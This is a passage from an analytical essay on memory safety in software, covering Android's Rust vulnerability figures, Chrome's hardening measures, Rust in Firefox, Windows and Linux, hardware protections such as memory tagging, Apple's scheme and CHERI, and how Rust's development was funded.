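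The figure of 1,000 vulnerabilities per million lines is probably not an average for all of Android's C and C++. In 2022 Google reported more than one vulnerability per thousand lines in "many" C and C++ components, and named media, Bluetooth and NFC (the short-range radio used for contactless payments). These components interpret complicated data from untrusted sources, which is where memory errors are most common and researchers look hardest. Google's *Rust in the Android platform* (2021) puts the existing code at tens of millions of lines. At that density, even 20 million lines would have produced 20,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities. According to SecurityWeek, Google had fixed close to 8,000 Android flaws of every kind since it began monthly updates in August 2015. That is at most 400 per million lines if there are 20 million lines, and at most 160 if there are 50 million. An average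 of 100 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines is a cautious guess.

The age of the code also matters, because people have had less time to find vulnerabilities in newer code. Android had about 1.5 million lines of Rust in December 2022, so at least 70% of the 5 million lines it had in November 2025 were less than three years old. The lifetime model gives a rough correction, assuming the first 1.5 million lines arrived evenly over 2021 and 2022 and the rest evenly after that. If vulnerabilities last 2.5 years on average, people would have found about half of those in the Rust code by now, and if they last 4.1 years, about 40%. The eventual density would then be two to three times the present one.

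Applying all these corrections at once, each in the direction least favorable to Rust, shrinks the gap from over 1,000 times to about 35 times. This calculation uses 100 per million for C and C++, the top of the Poisson range for Rust, and the longer lifetime. The difference is still very large, and the true figure is likely to be higher.

Differences in what the code does and how closely researchers examine it are harder to correct for. Google's early Rust code included Keystore2, which manages cryptographic keys, the software for ultra-wideband radio, and encrypted lookups of internet addresses. Security holes in any of these would be useful to attackers, so Google didn't just pick harmless components. But the 1.5 million lines of 2022 also included open-source libraries that these components depend on, and a phone may use only a small part of a library. The unused lines add to the total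 but give attackers little to target. Researchers may also prefer to search C++ code because they can expect to earn a reward sooner.

A fairer comparison would be between new Rust code and C++ code written in the same years, ideally in components that do similar work. C++ programmers in 2024 had better tools than those who wrote Android's media code, and they may well introduce fewer memory errors. Google is well placed to make this comparison because Android's Rust and C++ code have recently grown by similar amounts. Vander Stoep compares recent changes in this way for review time and rollbacks, but he uses the historical figure for vulnerabilities.

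Java provides some independent support. Google describes memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android's Java code as exceptionally rare, even though that code relies on small pieces of C and C++ to reach the lower levels of the system, much as Rust relies on unsafe blocks. The youth of the code can't explain this, because Android has contained a great deal of Java for much longer than it has contained Rust.

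### How much of the fall did the languages cause?

Hardly anyone disputes that code in a memory-safe language contains far fewer memory errors, but it is less clear how much of the fall from 223 to 36 came from the change of language. Google acknowledged in 2022 that correlation does not necessarily mean causation, but considered the languages a major factor.

The main rival explanation is that Google was making its C and C++ code safer at the same time. It introduced the Scudo allocator and several tools that detect memory errors on phones in use, and it extended its fuzzing. From Android 11 on, it also had C and C++ programs fill memory with a known value before using it, because a program that reads memory before writing to it may reveal leftover data. Such reads had historically caused 3–5% of Android's vulnerabilities, or 9 to 15 a year at the 2019 level, so this measure could account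 for at most about a tenth of the fall by 2022.

Google argues that such tools can't explain the whole change, because other projects adopted them without any major shift in the kinds of vulnerability they had. Those projects are the nearest thing to a control group, but Google does not name them or show that they used the tools as thoroughly as Android did. A somewhat better argument is that more fuzzing should raise the count for a while, because it uncovers old bugs and Google's figures include them.

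People usually take the timing as evidence that memory-safe languages caused the decline, since the share of Android's vulnerabilities that were memory-safety bugs had stayed near the industry's 70% and fell once developers began writing new code in those languages. The match with Google's simulation is weaker evidence than it sounds. The simulated switch starts slowly and most of its benefit comes late, whereas about three-quarters of Android's fall from 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities to 36 had happened by 2022.

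The lifetime model shows how odd this is. If vulnerabilities lasted 2.5 years on average and Android's programmers had introduced no memory errors after 2019, the yearly count would have fallen from 223 to about 67 by 2022. The actual count was 85, so programmers would have had to cut the number of new memory-safety vulnerabilities by almost 90%, all at once, in 2019. With a mean lifetime of 4.1 years, the count would have been 107 even if they had introduced none. Lifetimes in Android may be shorter than either figure, because Google found in 2021 that about half of its memory bugs were less than a year old. This suggests a mean of about 1.4 years, which would require a cut of about 70%.

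Android's mix of languages changed much more slowly. Google announced Rust support only in April 2021. Android 13, in 2022, was the first release in which memory-safe languages made up most of the new code, and 79% of its new low-level code was still C or C++. Net new C++ from Google's own developers began to fall only in 2023. Unless the model is badly wrong for Android, something else must have contributed substantially to the early fall in vulnerabilities. Safer C++ and better testing before release are the obvious candidates. A growing preference for Java and Kotlin over C++ could also have helped, but Google has not published yearly figures showing how much.

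A loss of interest in Android among researchers would not explain the drop in memory errors, because reports of other vulnerabilities doubled over the same period. Those reports are a rough control for anything that affects all kinds of vulnerability equally, such as the size of the rewards or the threshold for a "high" rating. From 2022 to 2024, however, they fell by about a quarter, so some of the drop in memory errors from 85 to 36 may reflect a general decline in reports. Memory errors still fell much more steeply, by 58%.

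Rust matters more when the count is compared with what it would have been without Rust. Google describes its Rust components as low-level software that it would otherwise have written in C++. At a cautious density of 100 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, 5 million lines of C++ would eventually have produced 500. If people had found half of those over the five years to 2025, that would average about 50 a year, compared with a total of 36 for 2024. This estimate is crude and probably too high because it includes unused library code, but it suggests that without Rust the count would have leveled off or risen again as Android grew, whatever Google did to its existing C++.

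Google is also the only source for these figures. Its staff chose which vulnerabilities to include, decided which were memory errors, and published the results in posts recommending the approach they had adopted. There is no sign that they misclassified the vulnerabilities, and the original bulletins are public. Google also releases the source code of its fixes within days, so an outside team could recount at least the vulnerabilities in Android's open-source code. An independent count with a stated method would be useful, especially for 2019 to 2022.

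The change of language probably explains less than half of the fall up to 2022 and most of the improvement since. Android contained very little Rust for part of this period, so the common claim that Rust took Android from 76% to below 20% overstates its effect.

### Reviews and rollbacks

Security measures usually slow developers down, so Google also looked at how the two languages affect everyday work. At Google, another programmer reviews each code change and may ask for revisions before accepting it. If an accepted change causes trouble, the team can withdraw it (a rollback).

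Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes need about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spend about 25% less time in review. Medium and large Rust changes are rolled back about a quarter as often. A team may roll back a change for any kind of fault, so the lower rate suggests that Rust also helps programmers avoid mistakes unrelated to memory. This would fit the design of the language, which, for instance, makes programmers deal with possible errors before using a result.

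Google took three precautions to make the comparison fair. It sorted changes into four size classes and compared Rust and C++ within each class. A Rust change tends to do slightly more than a C++ change of the same length, so matching by size, if anything, favors C++. Google included only changes by Android's own platform developers, many of whom write both languages. It also tracked the figures from 2023 to 2025 to see whether an early advantage faded as more people adopted Rust, but the rollback rate for Rust kept falling.

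The review figures changed noticeably between 2023 and 2024, and Google guesses that this was because its developers had gained experience with Rust. Most of Rust's advantage in review time seems to come from the largest changes. For smaller changes, review times were similar in the two languages or slightly shorter for Rust.

However, changes of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty and in their risk of breaking something, whatever the language. Much of Android's Rust is in new components, while a C++ change is more likely to alter old code that many other parts of the system depend on. The overlap between the two groups of developers makes the comparison fairer, but those who chose to learn Rust early may be more careful or more experienced than average. Google could address both problems by comparing changes by the same person in components of similar age. The present figures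 are good evidence that Rust did not slow the Android team down, and weaker evidence that it made the team faster.

### A Rust parser in the Pixel 10 modem

The counts for the Android platform probably leave out vulnerabilities in the modem, one of the most exposed parts of a phone. The modem communicates with the mobile network and runs its own software, separate from Android. On Google's Pixel phones, that software is tens of megabytes of executable code, most of it written in memory-unsafe languages. Google's Project Zero team has shown that an attacker could run code on a Pixel modem over the internet. Google responded with mitigations for the Pixel 9.

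Google's *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband*, published in April 2026, describes how the company replaced one component of the Pixel 10's modem software, the DNS parser, with a version written in Rust. DNS translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, and a parser extracts the information from an incoming message. Modems need DNS because mobile networks now carry nearly everything as internet data, and even call forwarding depends on it. DNS messages have a complicated format and come from outside the phone, so a mistake in a C parser can give an attacker a way in. Google cites a 2024 vulnerability as an example.

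The team used hickory-proto, an open-source Rust library, instead of writing a parser from scratch. They first had to adapt it to run without an ordinary operating system. The finished parser takes up 371 kilobytes, including 350 for the library and the more than 30 packages it depends on. Google accepted the size because the Pixel modem has memory to spare, but warns that smaller devices might not.

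When the team connected the parser to the old firmware, the build process unexpectedly replaced the modem's carefully tuned code for copying and filling memory with generic versions that came with Rust. The phone became slower and used more power until the team removed the generic versions. The parser can't work entirely in safe Rust, because after parsing a DNS reply it calls existing C functions to store the results in the modem's data structures. A mistake in those functions, or in converting data between the two languages, could still corrupt memory.

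The parser is the first code in any Pixel modem to be written in a memory-safe language, and it makes up at most a few percent of the firmware. There is no count yet to show whether it has prevented any vulnerabilities. Unlike most of Android's Rust, it replaces existing code. It handles data that attackers can send remotely, and earlier bugs in that area had given Google good reason to expect more.

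## Chrome, Windows, Linux and Apple: Rust beside hardened C and C++

Chrome, Windows, Linux and Apple's systems contain some code in memory-safe languages, but most of their low-level code is still C or C++. Their makers do not seem to have published figures comparable to Google's yearly counts for Android, so the evidence concerns single components and measures that make existing C and C++ safer. Those measures matter a great deal in a product like Chrome, which will depend on its old C++ for years whatever language its developers choose for new code.

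### Chrome's Rule of 2

Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* names three properties that are dangerous in combination:

- The code handles untrustworthy input, such as a file from a stranger's website.
- The programmer wrote it in an unsafe language, meaning C, C++ or assembly language.
- It runs with high privilege, for example in the browser process, which coordinates the rest of Chrome and can do anything the user can do.

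New code may have any two of these, but Chrome's security team generally refuses a change that has all three. An attacker could trigger a bug in code with all three, the bug could corrupt memory, and no sandbox would contain the damage.

Suppose a developer wants the browser process to display a PNG image from a website. Decoding it there in C++ would break the rule. The developer could decode it in a sandboxed process and pass only the pixels to the browser process, since a grid of pixels is much simpler to read than a PNG file. The browser could also accept only images cryptographically proven to come from Google, but that would exclude everyone else's images. The third option is a decoder in a memory-safe language, which can run in the browser process.

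For years the usual defense against memory-safety bugs was to run risky code in a sandboxed process. Chromium's developers complained that the overhead of an extra process sometimes kept them from shipping a feature. Rust therefore appeals to them for more than security, because it lets them do without the extra process.

Chromium doesn't follow the rule everywhere. It exempts a few C++ components that have simple input or have survived years of testing, such as a library that searches text for patterns. Some older code also breaks the rule. On Windows, for example, the process that handles network traffic uses C++ to process data from anyone on the internet, and it isn't sandboxed by default. Bawa (2026) reports in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* that the security team was still experimenting with a sandbox for it in early 2026.

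### Rust parsers for JSON, PNG and fonts

Chrome's developers started with parsers, which read complicated data from untrusted sources and have few connections to the rest of the browser. One parser reads JSON, a text format for exchanging data. On Android, Chrome used to pass JSON through a checker written in Java before giving it to the C++ parser. In 2024 Chrome switched to a Rust parser on nearly every platform and ran it directly in the browser process. Decoding a typical message became 25–40% faster. Much of this speedup probably comes from avoiding a separate sandboxed process, so it is better evidence of how much sandboxing slows parsing than of how fast Rust is.

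Chrome 139 then stopped using libpng, the C library that had read its PNG files (Bawa, 2025, *Q3 2025 Summary from Chrome Security*). The team hopes to eventually parse all images in memory-safe code.

Fonts are the best documented case. A web font can contain small programs that adjust the shapes of its letters, so processing a font can mean running a stranger's code. On Android, ChromeOS and Linux, Chrome relied on a C library called FreeType and protected users with a sandbox, constant fuzzing, and a program that checked fonts in advance. Vulnerabilities still reached users. *Memory safety for web fonts* (Röttsches, Sheeter and Brokaw, 2025) estimates that dealing with the bugs the fuzzers found took at least a quarter of one engineer's time. The fuzzers also missed bugs, because their random changes usually make a font invalid and the library rejects it before reaching the deeper code.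 One high-severity flaw took more than ten months to find.

The Rust replacement, Skrifa, treats raw bytes from the font file as structured data without copying them, which would normally require unsafe code. The team left this to bytemuck, a widely used library made for it, so that reviewers have only one place to check. They also built a tool that compares the output of FreeType and Skrifa, because users would complain about badly drawn letters even if the code was safe. OSNews reported that Chrome was already using Skrifa on Linux, Android and ChromeOS.

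By March 2025, about nine months of fuzzing had found 39 bugs in the new code, none of them critical for security. Some made text display incorrectly, and others caused controlled crashes. This comparison is closer than the one Android's figures offer, because Skrifa does the same job as FreeType. But fuzzers have trouble reaching the deep parts of any font library, so the absence of serious bugs in their results is weaker evidence than it sounds. Rust's checks are a better reason for confidence, because they also apply to the code the fuzzers did not reach.

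### Rust in the browser process

In late 2025 the security team began a more ambitious conversion, of a component called ChildProcessSecurityPolicy. It runs in the browser process and decides which websites' data each less privileged process may use. If an attacker takes over the process that displays a malicious page, this component should stop that process from getting the user's bank cookies. By April 2026 the team was testing a partial move to Rust in Canary, Chrome's earliest public test version.

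The team also removed nearly all the cases in which a security check failed because it lacked information it needed. This is a logic problem that Rust's compiler would not necessarily detect, so at least part of the improvement came from engineers re-examining the old design.

All this is a small part of Chrome, which is still mostly C++. Google is building a kit that gives Rust programmers direct access to Chromium's basic functions, so that choosing Rust for a new component becomes routine. Until that happens on a large scale, there is no reason to expect Chrome's memory errors to fall as Android's did, and the many errors in 2026 are not evidence against the method.

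### MiraclePtr and use-after-free errors

Google's engineers considered about ten designs before settling on the one behind MiraclePtr, which makes use-after-free errors in C++ harder to exploit. Google (2022) describes how it works:

1. Developers replace an ordinary C++ pointer with a type called `raw_ptr`.
2. Chrome's allocator adds a hidden counter to each block of memory. The counter records how many of these special pointers lead to the block.
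3. When the program releases a block, the allocator looks at the counter. If it is zero, the memory is free for reuse.
4. If the counter is above zero, the allocator fills the block with a fixed pattern and sets it aside until the counter reaches zero.

In the earlier example, a script removed an image from a page while another part of the browser kept a pointer to it. If that pointer were a `raw_ptr`, it would lead to the fixed pattern instead of text the attacker had chosen. The browser would probably still crash at the next redraw, so MiraclePtr mitigates the bug but doesn't fix it.

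The engineers converted more than 15,000 pointers before switching MiraclePtr on for some users in June 2022. Google (2024) examined 168 reports of use-after-free errors since the launch. MiraclePtr protected against 57% of them, or about 96. The sample leaves out bugs in the sandboxed renderer processes, which display web pages and did not yet have the protection. The remaining gaps included pointers inside vectors and in some third-party libraries.

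The counters increased the browser process's memory use by 5.5–8% on desktop computers and about 2% on Android, although the increase across all of Chrome's processes was only 1–3%. The crashes also led Google to bugs it had missed. In one year, Google identified six critical vulnerabilities in the standard version of Chrome, five of them by investigating MiraclePtr crash reports. It had also found an earlier bug this way and fixed it several months before its researchers saw attackers using it against another browser built on the same code.

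Use-after-free errors were still common in Chrome in 2026. They made up six of the seven critical bugs in one mid-year update, according to a copy of Google's release notes kept by FreeBSD, an operating system project. Google (2026) lists another in ANGLE, a graphics library in Chrome 152. In November, The Hacker News' *Google Chrome* (2026) reported that attackers were exploiting one in the code that handles XML, a text format for structured data.

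These lists alone don't show that MiraclePtr failed, because Google still fixes bugs that MiraclePtr makes harmless. But in 2024 Google began lowering the severity of such bugs by one level. If it still does, the listed bugs rated critical are probably ones that MiraclePtr didn't make harmless. Google is now extending MiraclePtr to more libraries, including ANGLE. A related system, MiracleObject, is supposed to neutralize up to 90% of use-after-free errors in the main thread of the process that handles graphics, with some loss of speed.

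### Checked spans and a hardened library

A C++ function that works on an array often receives a pointer to the first element and, separately, the array's length. C++ doesn't require the programmer to check an index against that length. A span keeps the pointer and the length together and checks each index before using it, much as Rust does.

Chromium's developers are using a compiler warning to find and replace arithmetic on raw pointers and similar operations. They turned the warning on for the whole code base, exempted most of it, and began removing the exemptions. Chromium's *Preventing OOB through Unsafe Buffers errors (aka Spanification)* explains that the usual replacement is a span. Programmers who have to keep a raw pointer must mark the expression and add a comment explaining why it is safe for every possible input. The marked code is something like a Rust unsafe block inside C++.

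By July 2026, 97% of Chrome's first-party code compiled cleanly with the warnings on. *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) gave 78% for half a year earlier, up from 65% at the start of 2025. The two earlier figures include code from closely related projects, so the rise from 78% to 97% exaggerates the progress made in 2026. The 97% is also not the share of overflows that the warnings prevent, because marked exceptions don't produce a warning and Chrome also ships parts of about 1,700 outside projects, many of which have yet to adopt the checks.

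Google added another set of checks with much less editing. Newer versions of the standard C++ library have a hardened mode that checks the index whenever code reads an element of a vector. Google turned it on in Chrome in 2022 and later on its servers. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) reports that services such as Search and Gmail slowed down by 0.3% on average. The checks exposed over 1,000 bugs, some more than ten years old. Segmentation faults, crashes caused by accessing forbidden memory, became 30% less frequent.

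These are bugs and crashes, not confirmed vulnerabilities, although the checks did disrupt one of Google's practice attacks on its own systems. The low cost is perhaps the more important result. C++ libraries left out such checks for the sake of speed, and 0.3% is a small price for most programs. (A few routines at Google still skip the checks for speed.)

Neither a hardened library nor MiraclePtr would catch the error in the four-line C++ program from the section on Rust's compiler, but that compiler rejects the equivalent Rust program. The C++ program keeps a reference called `first` to an element of a vector, and the vector then moves its elements to a new block of memory. A hardened library would stop an attempt to read `scores[100]`, but not the use of `first`, because that is a temporal error. MiraclePtr would miss it because `first` is a local reference, and by 2024 MiraclePtr covered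 only pointers stored in objects and some that code saves for a later function call.

Very little of the measured improvement described here comes from Rust. The 57%, the 1,000 bugs and the 30% all come from changes to C++. Rust's contribution is a few parsers in which overflows and use-after-free errors have become very unlikely, and Google has not published figures for how many vulnerabilities this prevented. Google still expects diminishing returns from the run-time measures within a few years, partly because even hardened C++ needs a sandbox under the Rule of 2.

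### Firefox's style component

Mozilla used Rust in its browser well before Google did. Mozilla lists a parser for MP4 video files, which shipped in Firefox 48, as an early Rust component. The first large component came in 2017 and works out how each element of a web page should look. It replaced about 160,000 lines of C++, according to Rust Blog's *Fearless Concurrency in Firefox Quantum* (2017). Mozilla made the change mainly for speed, having twice tried and failed to make the C++ version process several parts of a page at once.

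Two years later, in Mozilla's *Implications of Rewriting a Browser Component in Rust* (2019), Diane Hosfelt reviewed the 69 security bugs in Firefox's old style code since 2002. She sorted them by cause and judged that 51, or 73.9%, would have been impossible if Mozilla had used Rust from the start. Those 51 were memory errors, missing bounds checks, null or uninitialized variables, and integer overflows, in which a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it. Mozilla had rated 34 of the 69 bugs critical or high, and 32 of those were related to memory.

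"Impossible" needs qualification. Hosfelt analyzes one bug in which C++ code used an index meant for one list to look up an entry in another, and read past the end. The Rust compiler would accept a literal translation, but the program would panic at the bad index, so the bug would remain as a crash. Integer overflow is a more doubtful category. In a release build, Rust lets a number that grows too large wrap around to a small one unless the programmer asks for a check. Rust still prevents the memory error that might follow, but not a wrong result.

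The rewrite also brought back an old vulnerability. Browsers show visited links in a different color, and websites must not be able to detect which ones. The C++ code had a check that blocked one way of doing this with SVG images. The engineers overlooked the check when they wrote the Rust version, so websites could again discover a user's browsing history. Mozilla had automated tests for this kind of leak, but to speed up testing, its engineers had temporarily turned off the mechanism that ran them.

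So 73.9% is probably too high an estimate of the net benefit, because it leaves out the new bugs that come with any rewrite. It also doesn't independently support the figures near 70% from Microsoft and Chromium, since all of them mainly measure how many known bugs were memory errors. The share among the most serious bugs is more impressive, though there were only 34 of them and the judgment came from the organization where Rust began.

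### Rust in Windows

In 2023 David Weston, who led operating-system security at Microsoft, said that engineers had rewritten much of the Windows font library in Rust. The library then contained about 152,000 lines of Rust and 96,000 of C++. They had also written about 36,000 lines of Rust for the part of the kernel that keeps track of areas of the screen. A common estimate puts Windows at around 50 million lines, so the Rust in these two parts came to about 0.4% of it. Windows contains more Rust now, but Microsoft does not seem to have published the total or compared vulnerabilities before and after the conversions.

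In 2025 the security company Check Point reported that a malformed picture could make the kernel component's Rust code fail a bounds check. Because the code ran in the kernel, the failure crashed the whole computer. As in the Cloudflare outage, stopping was probably safer than what C++ might have done, but it still did harm.

### Rust in the Linux kernel

Linux developers added Rust support in version 6.1 of the kernel at the end of 2022, as an experiment they could cancel. They wanted to know whether Rust was worth the trade-offs "technically, procedurally and socially", as Ojeda (2025) wrote in the patch that ended the experiment. In December 2025 the leading maintainers decided at their annual meeting that it was. LWN's *The (successful) end of the kernel Rust experiment* (2025) describes a consensus that Rust is now a core part of the kernel.

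By then the kernel included the Rust version of Binder and parts of Nova, a driver for NVIDIA graphics processors (Corbet, 2025, *The state of the kernel Rust experiment*). A daily.dev summary of the article adds that millions of Android 16 devices contain Rust kernel code and that the amount of Rust in the kernel had grown fivefold in a year. Rust still made up well under 1% of the kernel's roughly 40 million lines. Most of it is new drivers and the wrappers they use to call existing C code. The graphics driver maintainers plan to require Rust for new drivers within about a year, so Rust's share should rise fastest there.

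Even after the decision, Rust can't be used everywhere that Linux runs. DevClass' *Rust boosted by permanent adoption for Linux kernel code* (2025) quotes Ojeda's warning that some configurations, processor types and compilers still don't work. Support for GCC, the compiler that Linux developers have traditionally used, remained experimental, according to the patch text on LWN. GCC support matters for older or unusual processors that Rust's main compiler does not support.

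Some maintainers had objected strongly. Ted Ts'o, who works on filesystems, said in 2024 that Rust's supporters could not force every filesystem developer to learn the language. In early 2025 Christoph Hellwig, who maintained the code that lets devices exchange data with memory directly, opposed a Rust wrapper for it. He argued that a kernel in two languages would become impossible to maintain. If a developer changes how other code has to call a C routine, any Rust wrapper around that routine stops working until someone repairs the wrapper.

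The Rust developers replied that they would maintain the wrapper themselves and that it did not change Hellwig's files. Linus Torvalds, who has the final say on the kernel, sided with them. He said maintainers could ignore Rust but could not decide who used their code. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases and sees most of the kernel's bug fixes, argued that most of those bugs come from small mistakes in C that Rust prevents.

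Torvalds decided who does the extra work of mixing languages, but Hellwig was right that this work is lasting, and it will grow as Rust drivers use more parts of the kernel. The arrangement depends on having enough people who know both languages. The benefit of Rust probably outweighs the extra work for new drivers, which are numerous and often come from hardware companies with little kernel experience. Rewriting the stable C code at the center of the kernel is harder to justify, and the December decision doesn't require it.

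### Memory tagging

Changes to the processor can protect C and C++ programs that nobody has time to rewrite. Memory tagging, which Arm developed for its processor designs, works like this:

1. The processor keeps a tag of 4 bits, a number from 0 to 15, for every 16 cells of memory.
2. When a program reserves a block, the allocator chooses a tag for it. It stores the tag with the memory and also puts it in bits of the pointer that the address doesn't need.
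3. At each access, the processor compares the pointer's tag with the memory's tag.
4. If they differ, it reports an error, and the program normally stops.
5. When the program releases the block, the allocator changes the memory's tag, so old pointers no longer match.

According to Chip Security Notes' *MTE*, storing the tags takes 3.125% of the memory. In the earlier example, a login form copies 40 characters into a block of 16 cells. The 17th would land in a neighboring block, which usually has a different tag, so the program would usually stop there.

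If the tags are random, one pair in 16 matches by chance, and the processor misses the error. If the allocator always gives neighboring blocks different tags, the processor detects every overflow that runs straight into the next block, but an attacker who can jump further ahead may still find a matching tag. Tags also can't separate two items inside the same block.

A 15 in 16 chance of stopping an exploit is more useful against a large attack than against a single one. Suppose an attacker targets 1,000 phones with an exploit that needs one lucky match on each. It gets past the check on about 62 and crashes the program on the other 938, which gives the phone's maker a good chance of finding the flaw. If the attacker has only one target, there may be no earlier crash to warn anyone.

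An attacker who can learn the tag doesn't have to guess it. In 2024 researchers demonstrated an attack called TikTag that reveals tags within seconds. It exploits speculative execution, in which a processor starts on instructions before determining whether the program will need them. Arm's original design also lets the processor delay reporting a mismatch, which makes programs faster but may give an attacker time to finish.

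### Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement

Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* presents a combination of three protections, which Apple introduced in 2025 with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air.

The first works without tags. The allocators keep different types of object in separate areas of memory, so a released block normally goes to another object of a similar type. In the browser example, the memory of a removed image could go to another image but not to text from the page, so the attacker could not easily pass the text off as an image description. Apple's *Towards the next generation of XNU memory safety* describes the kernel's version, `kalloc_type`. Apple's engineers had to change their code to use it, and The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple's new memory protection?* (2025) cites an estimate that they had converted 95% of the iOS kernel code by iOS 16. Jamf's *MTE as a microscope*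 notes that this part also protects older devices.

The second protection is an improved form of memory tagging that Apple developed with Arm. The tags still have 4 bits, but the processor always reports a mismatch immediately. The improved form also closes a gap involving untagged memory that made the original easier to bypass, according to 8kSec's *Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) on iOS Deep Dive*. The third protection is a set of measures to keep attackers from learning the tags, including through speculative execution.

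Each protection covers a weakness in another. Sorting memory by type does little against an overflow from one object into another of the same type, but the tags will probably catch it. If an attacker guesses a tag correctly, the memory they reach is likely to hold the wrong type of object for their purpose. Modern phone attacks also tend to need several memory errors in a row. If two steps each depend on an independent guess, the chance of success drops from 1 in 16 to 1 in 256.

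An attacker may still get past this protection by luck, by finding a new way to read the tags, or by using a flaw that tags don't cover. The protection requires a new device with an A19, M5 or later processor, according to Apple's platform guide. Apple turned it on for the kernel and other parts that attackers often target, but developers of other apps have to enable it themselves.

### CHERI's capabilities

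The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International have worked on a more radical design, CHERI, since 2010. It replaces each pointer with a capability, which contains an address, the limits of the memory it can access and a list of permitted uses. On a 64-bit machine a capability takes 128 bits, twice the size of an ordinary pointer.

1. When a program reserves a block, the allocator returns a capability with limits that match the block.
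2. The program can narrow these limits, for example before passing part of the block to another routine. It cannot widen them.
3. For each place in memory that can hold a capability, the processor keeps a hidden bit that marks a genuine one. If a program writes ordinary data there, the processor clears the bit.
4. At each access, the processor checks the hidden bit, the limits and the permissions. If any check fails, it stops the access.

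Writing the 17th character of the login name always fails, whatever lies next to the block. An attacker who knows the address of a secret still can't use that address, because ordinary data never becomes a capability.

Preventing temporal errors takes another step, because an old capability keeps its limits after the program releases the block. CHERI systems can set released memory aside, search the computer's memory for capabilities that still point to it, and clear their hidden bits. The allocator reuses the block only after this is done. Before the search, a program can still read or change the block's old contents by mistake, but it can't reach newly allocated data through the old capability. The search resembles garbage collection and takes a similar amount of time.

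Programmers have to change little code to use CHERI. Robert Watson and colleagues at Cambridge adapted about six million lines of C and C++ desktop software by editing some 1,600 of them, or roughly 0.026%. The obstacle is that ordinary phones and PCs don't have the hardware, so a phone maker who wants protection now has to use memory tagging. Arm built prototype CHERI boards called Morello for researchers, and a few companies are working on small CHERI processors for embedded devices.

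### The routes compared

| Route | Errors covered | Strength | Main cost | Changes to code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Rust | Overflows, use-after-free, data races | Certain, if the compiler and any unsafe code are correct | Training, some run-time checks | New code or a rewrite |
| Sandbox | Prevents none, limits the damage | Depends on the sandbox having no holes | Memory and time for extra processes | Splitting the program into processes |
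| Hardened C++ library | Overflows in library types such as vectors | Certain where the checks apply | About 0.3% of speed at Google | Very few |
| Checked spans | Overflows through array pointers | Certain in converted code | Small run-time cost, much editing | Many |
| MiraclePtr | Use-after-free | Strong for covered pointers; 57% of reports in Chrome | 5.5–8% more memory in the desktop browser process | Thousands of pointers |
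| Memory tagging | Overflows between blocks, use-after-free | About 15 in 16 with random tags; certain for some overflows | About 3% of memory, a new processor | Mainly the allocator |
| Apple's scheme | As for tagging | High chance, with extra obstacles for the attacker | A new device | Mainly Apple's own code |
| CHERI | Overflows; use-after-free with the memory search | Certain for accesses outside the limits; old pointers cannot reach reused memory | New processors, larger pointers, time for searches | Recompiling and a few edits |

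Most of these approaches can work together, and a vendor with tens of millions of lines of C++ has good reason to use several. Rust is the only one that reports a use-after-free error before the program runs. The others take effect only when the faulty code runs, perhaps on a customer's phone, and then someone has to work out from the crash which line to fix.

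## Who built the remedy and what rewarded them

Security research rewards people who break things. A successful attack makes a good conference talk, and software makers usually give public credit to whoever reported a flaw. Many also pay. Someone who prevents a bug has much less to show, because the attacks it would have allowed never happen. Rust came mostly from language designers and browser engineers, so its invention largely didn't depend on the prestige of breaking things. Large companies' decisions to use Rust depended on that prestige much more.

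### From Cyclone to the Rust Foundation

Most of the ideas in Rust are old. One of its sources was Cyclone, a safer version of C that researchers at Cornell University and AT&T developed in the early 2000s. Cyclone's compiler tracked which region of memory each pointer referred to and rejected programs that might use a pointer after freeing its region. Rust's lifetimes do a similar job. Few programmers used Cyclone, but its designers worked in research, where a published paper counts as a success even if the language doesn't spread.

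Graydon Hoare, a programmer at Mozilla, began Rust in 2006 as a personal project. According to The Next Web (2024), a software crash had stopped the elevator in his apartment building, and he had to climb 21 flights of stairs. He thought it ridiculous that computer people "couldn't even make an elevator that works without crashing", a complaint about reliability rather than security.

Hoare worked on Rust for about three years before telling his colleagues about it. In *Project Servo* (2010), his slides for a Mozilla meeting, he called it a "spare-time kinda thing" and presented it as technology from the past. He assured his audience that nobody was rewriting the browser, which he considered impossible. Seven years later, Mozilla replaced Firefox's style code with code written in Rust.

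Mozilla began sponsoring Rust in 2009 because its executives saw a chance to build a safer browser engine. It assigned engineers to the language and to Servo, an experimental engine that Samsung also helped fund. Servo's developers tried out new Rust features and reported what worked. Hoare left the project in 2013. When later asked to sum up its history, he said "we got lucky" and, according to Packt, mentioned Mozilla's willingness to pay for so long.

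Until version 1.0 in May 2015, Rust changed so much between releases that companies could hardly rely on it. After that it grew quickly, and by 2018 its official teams had over a hundred members, according to the Rust Blog's *Rust turns three* (2018). The Rust Blog's *4 Years Of Rust* (2019) lists among its achievements four consecutive years as the "most loved" language in a survey of programmers, more than 25,000 published libraries, and over 100 local groups in 42 countries. Rust's developers therefore had their own kind of prestige, from making something other programmers liked.

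Their funding was less secure. In August 2020 Mozilla laid off about a quarter of its staff and disbanded the Servo team, which made people worry about Rust's future. Six months later, companies including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Huawei and Mozilla set up the Rust Foundation to own the trademarks, pay for servers and give grants to developers. In 2024 Google gave the foundation $1 million to help make Rust easier to combine with C++, which was in Google's interest because it has so much C++ code.

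| Group | Who paid | Main rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Designers of Cyclone and similar languages | Universities and corporate laboratories | Publications |
| Hoare until 2009 | Nobody | The work itself |
| Rust and Servo engineers | Mozilla, with Samsung for Servo | Salaries, the prospect of a safer and faster browser |
| Rust volunteers | Mostly nobody | Influence on a popular language |
| Teams that adopted Rust | Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other employers | Salaries; for the employers, fewer vulnerabilities, faster software or quicker delivery |
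| People who find flaws | Reward programs, employers, buyers of exploits | Money, public credit, conference talks |

Security was only one of the companies' motives. Mozilla also wanted speed, and Amazon's engineers mentioned safety, performance and Rust's lower energy use compared with Java.

### How Google nearly removed cross-site scripting

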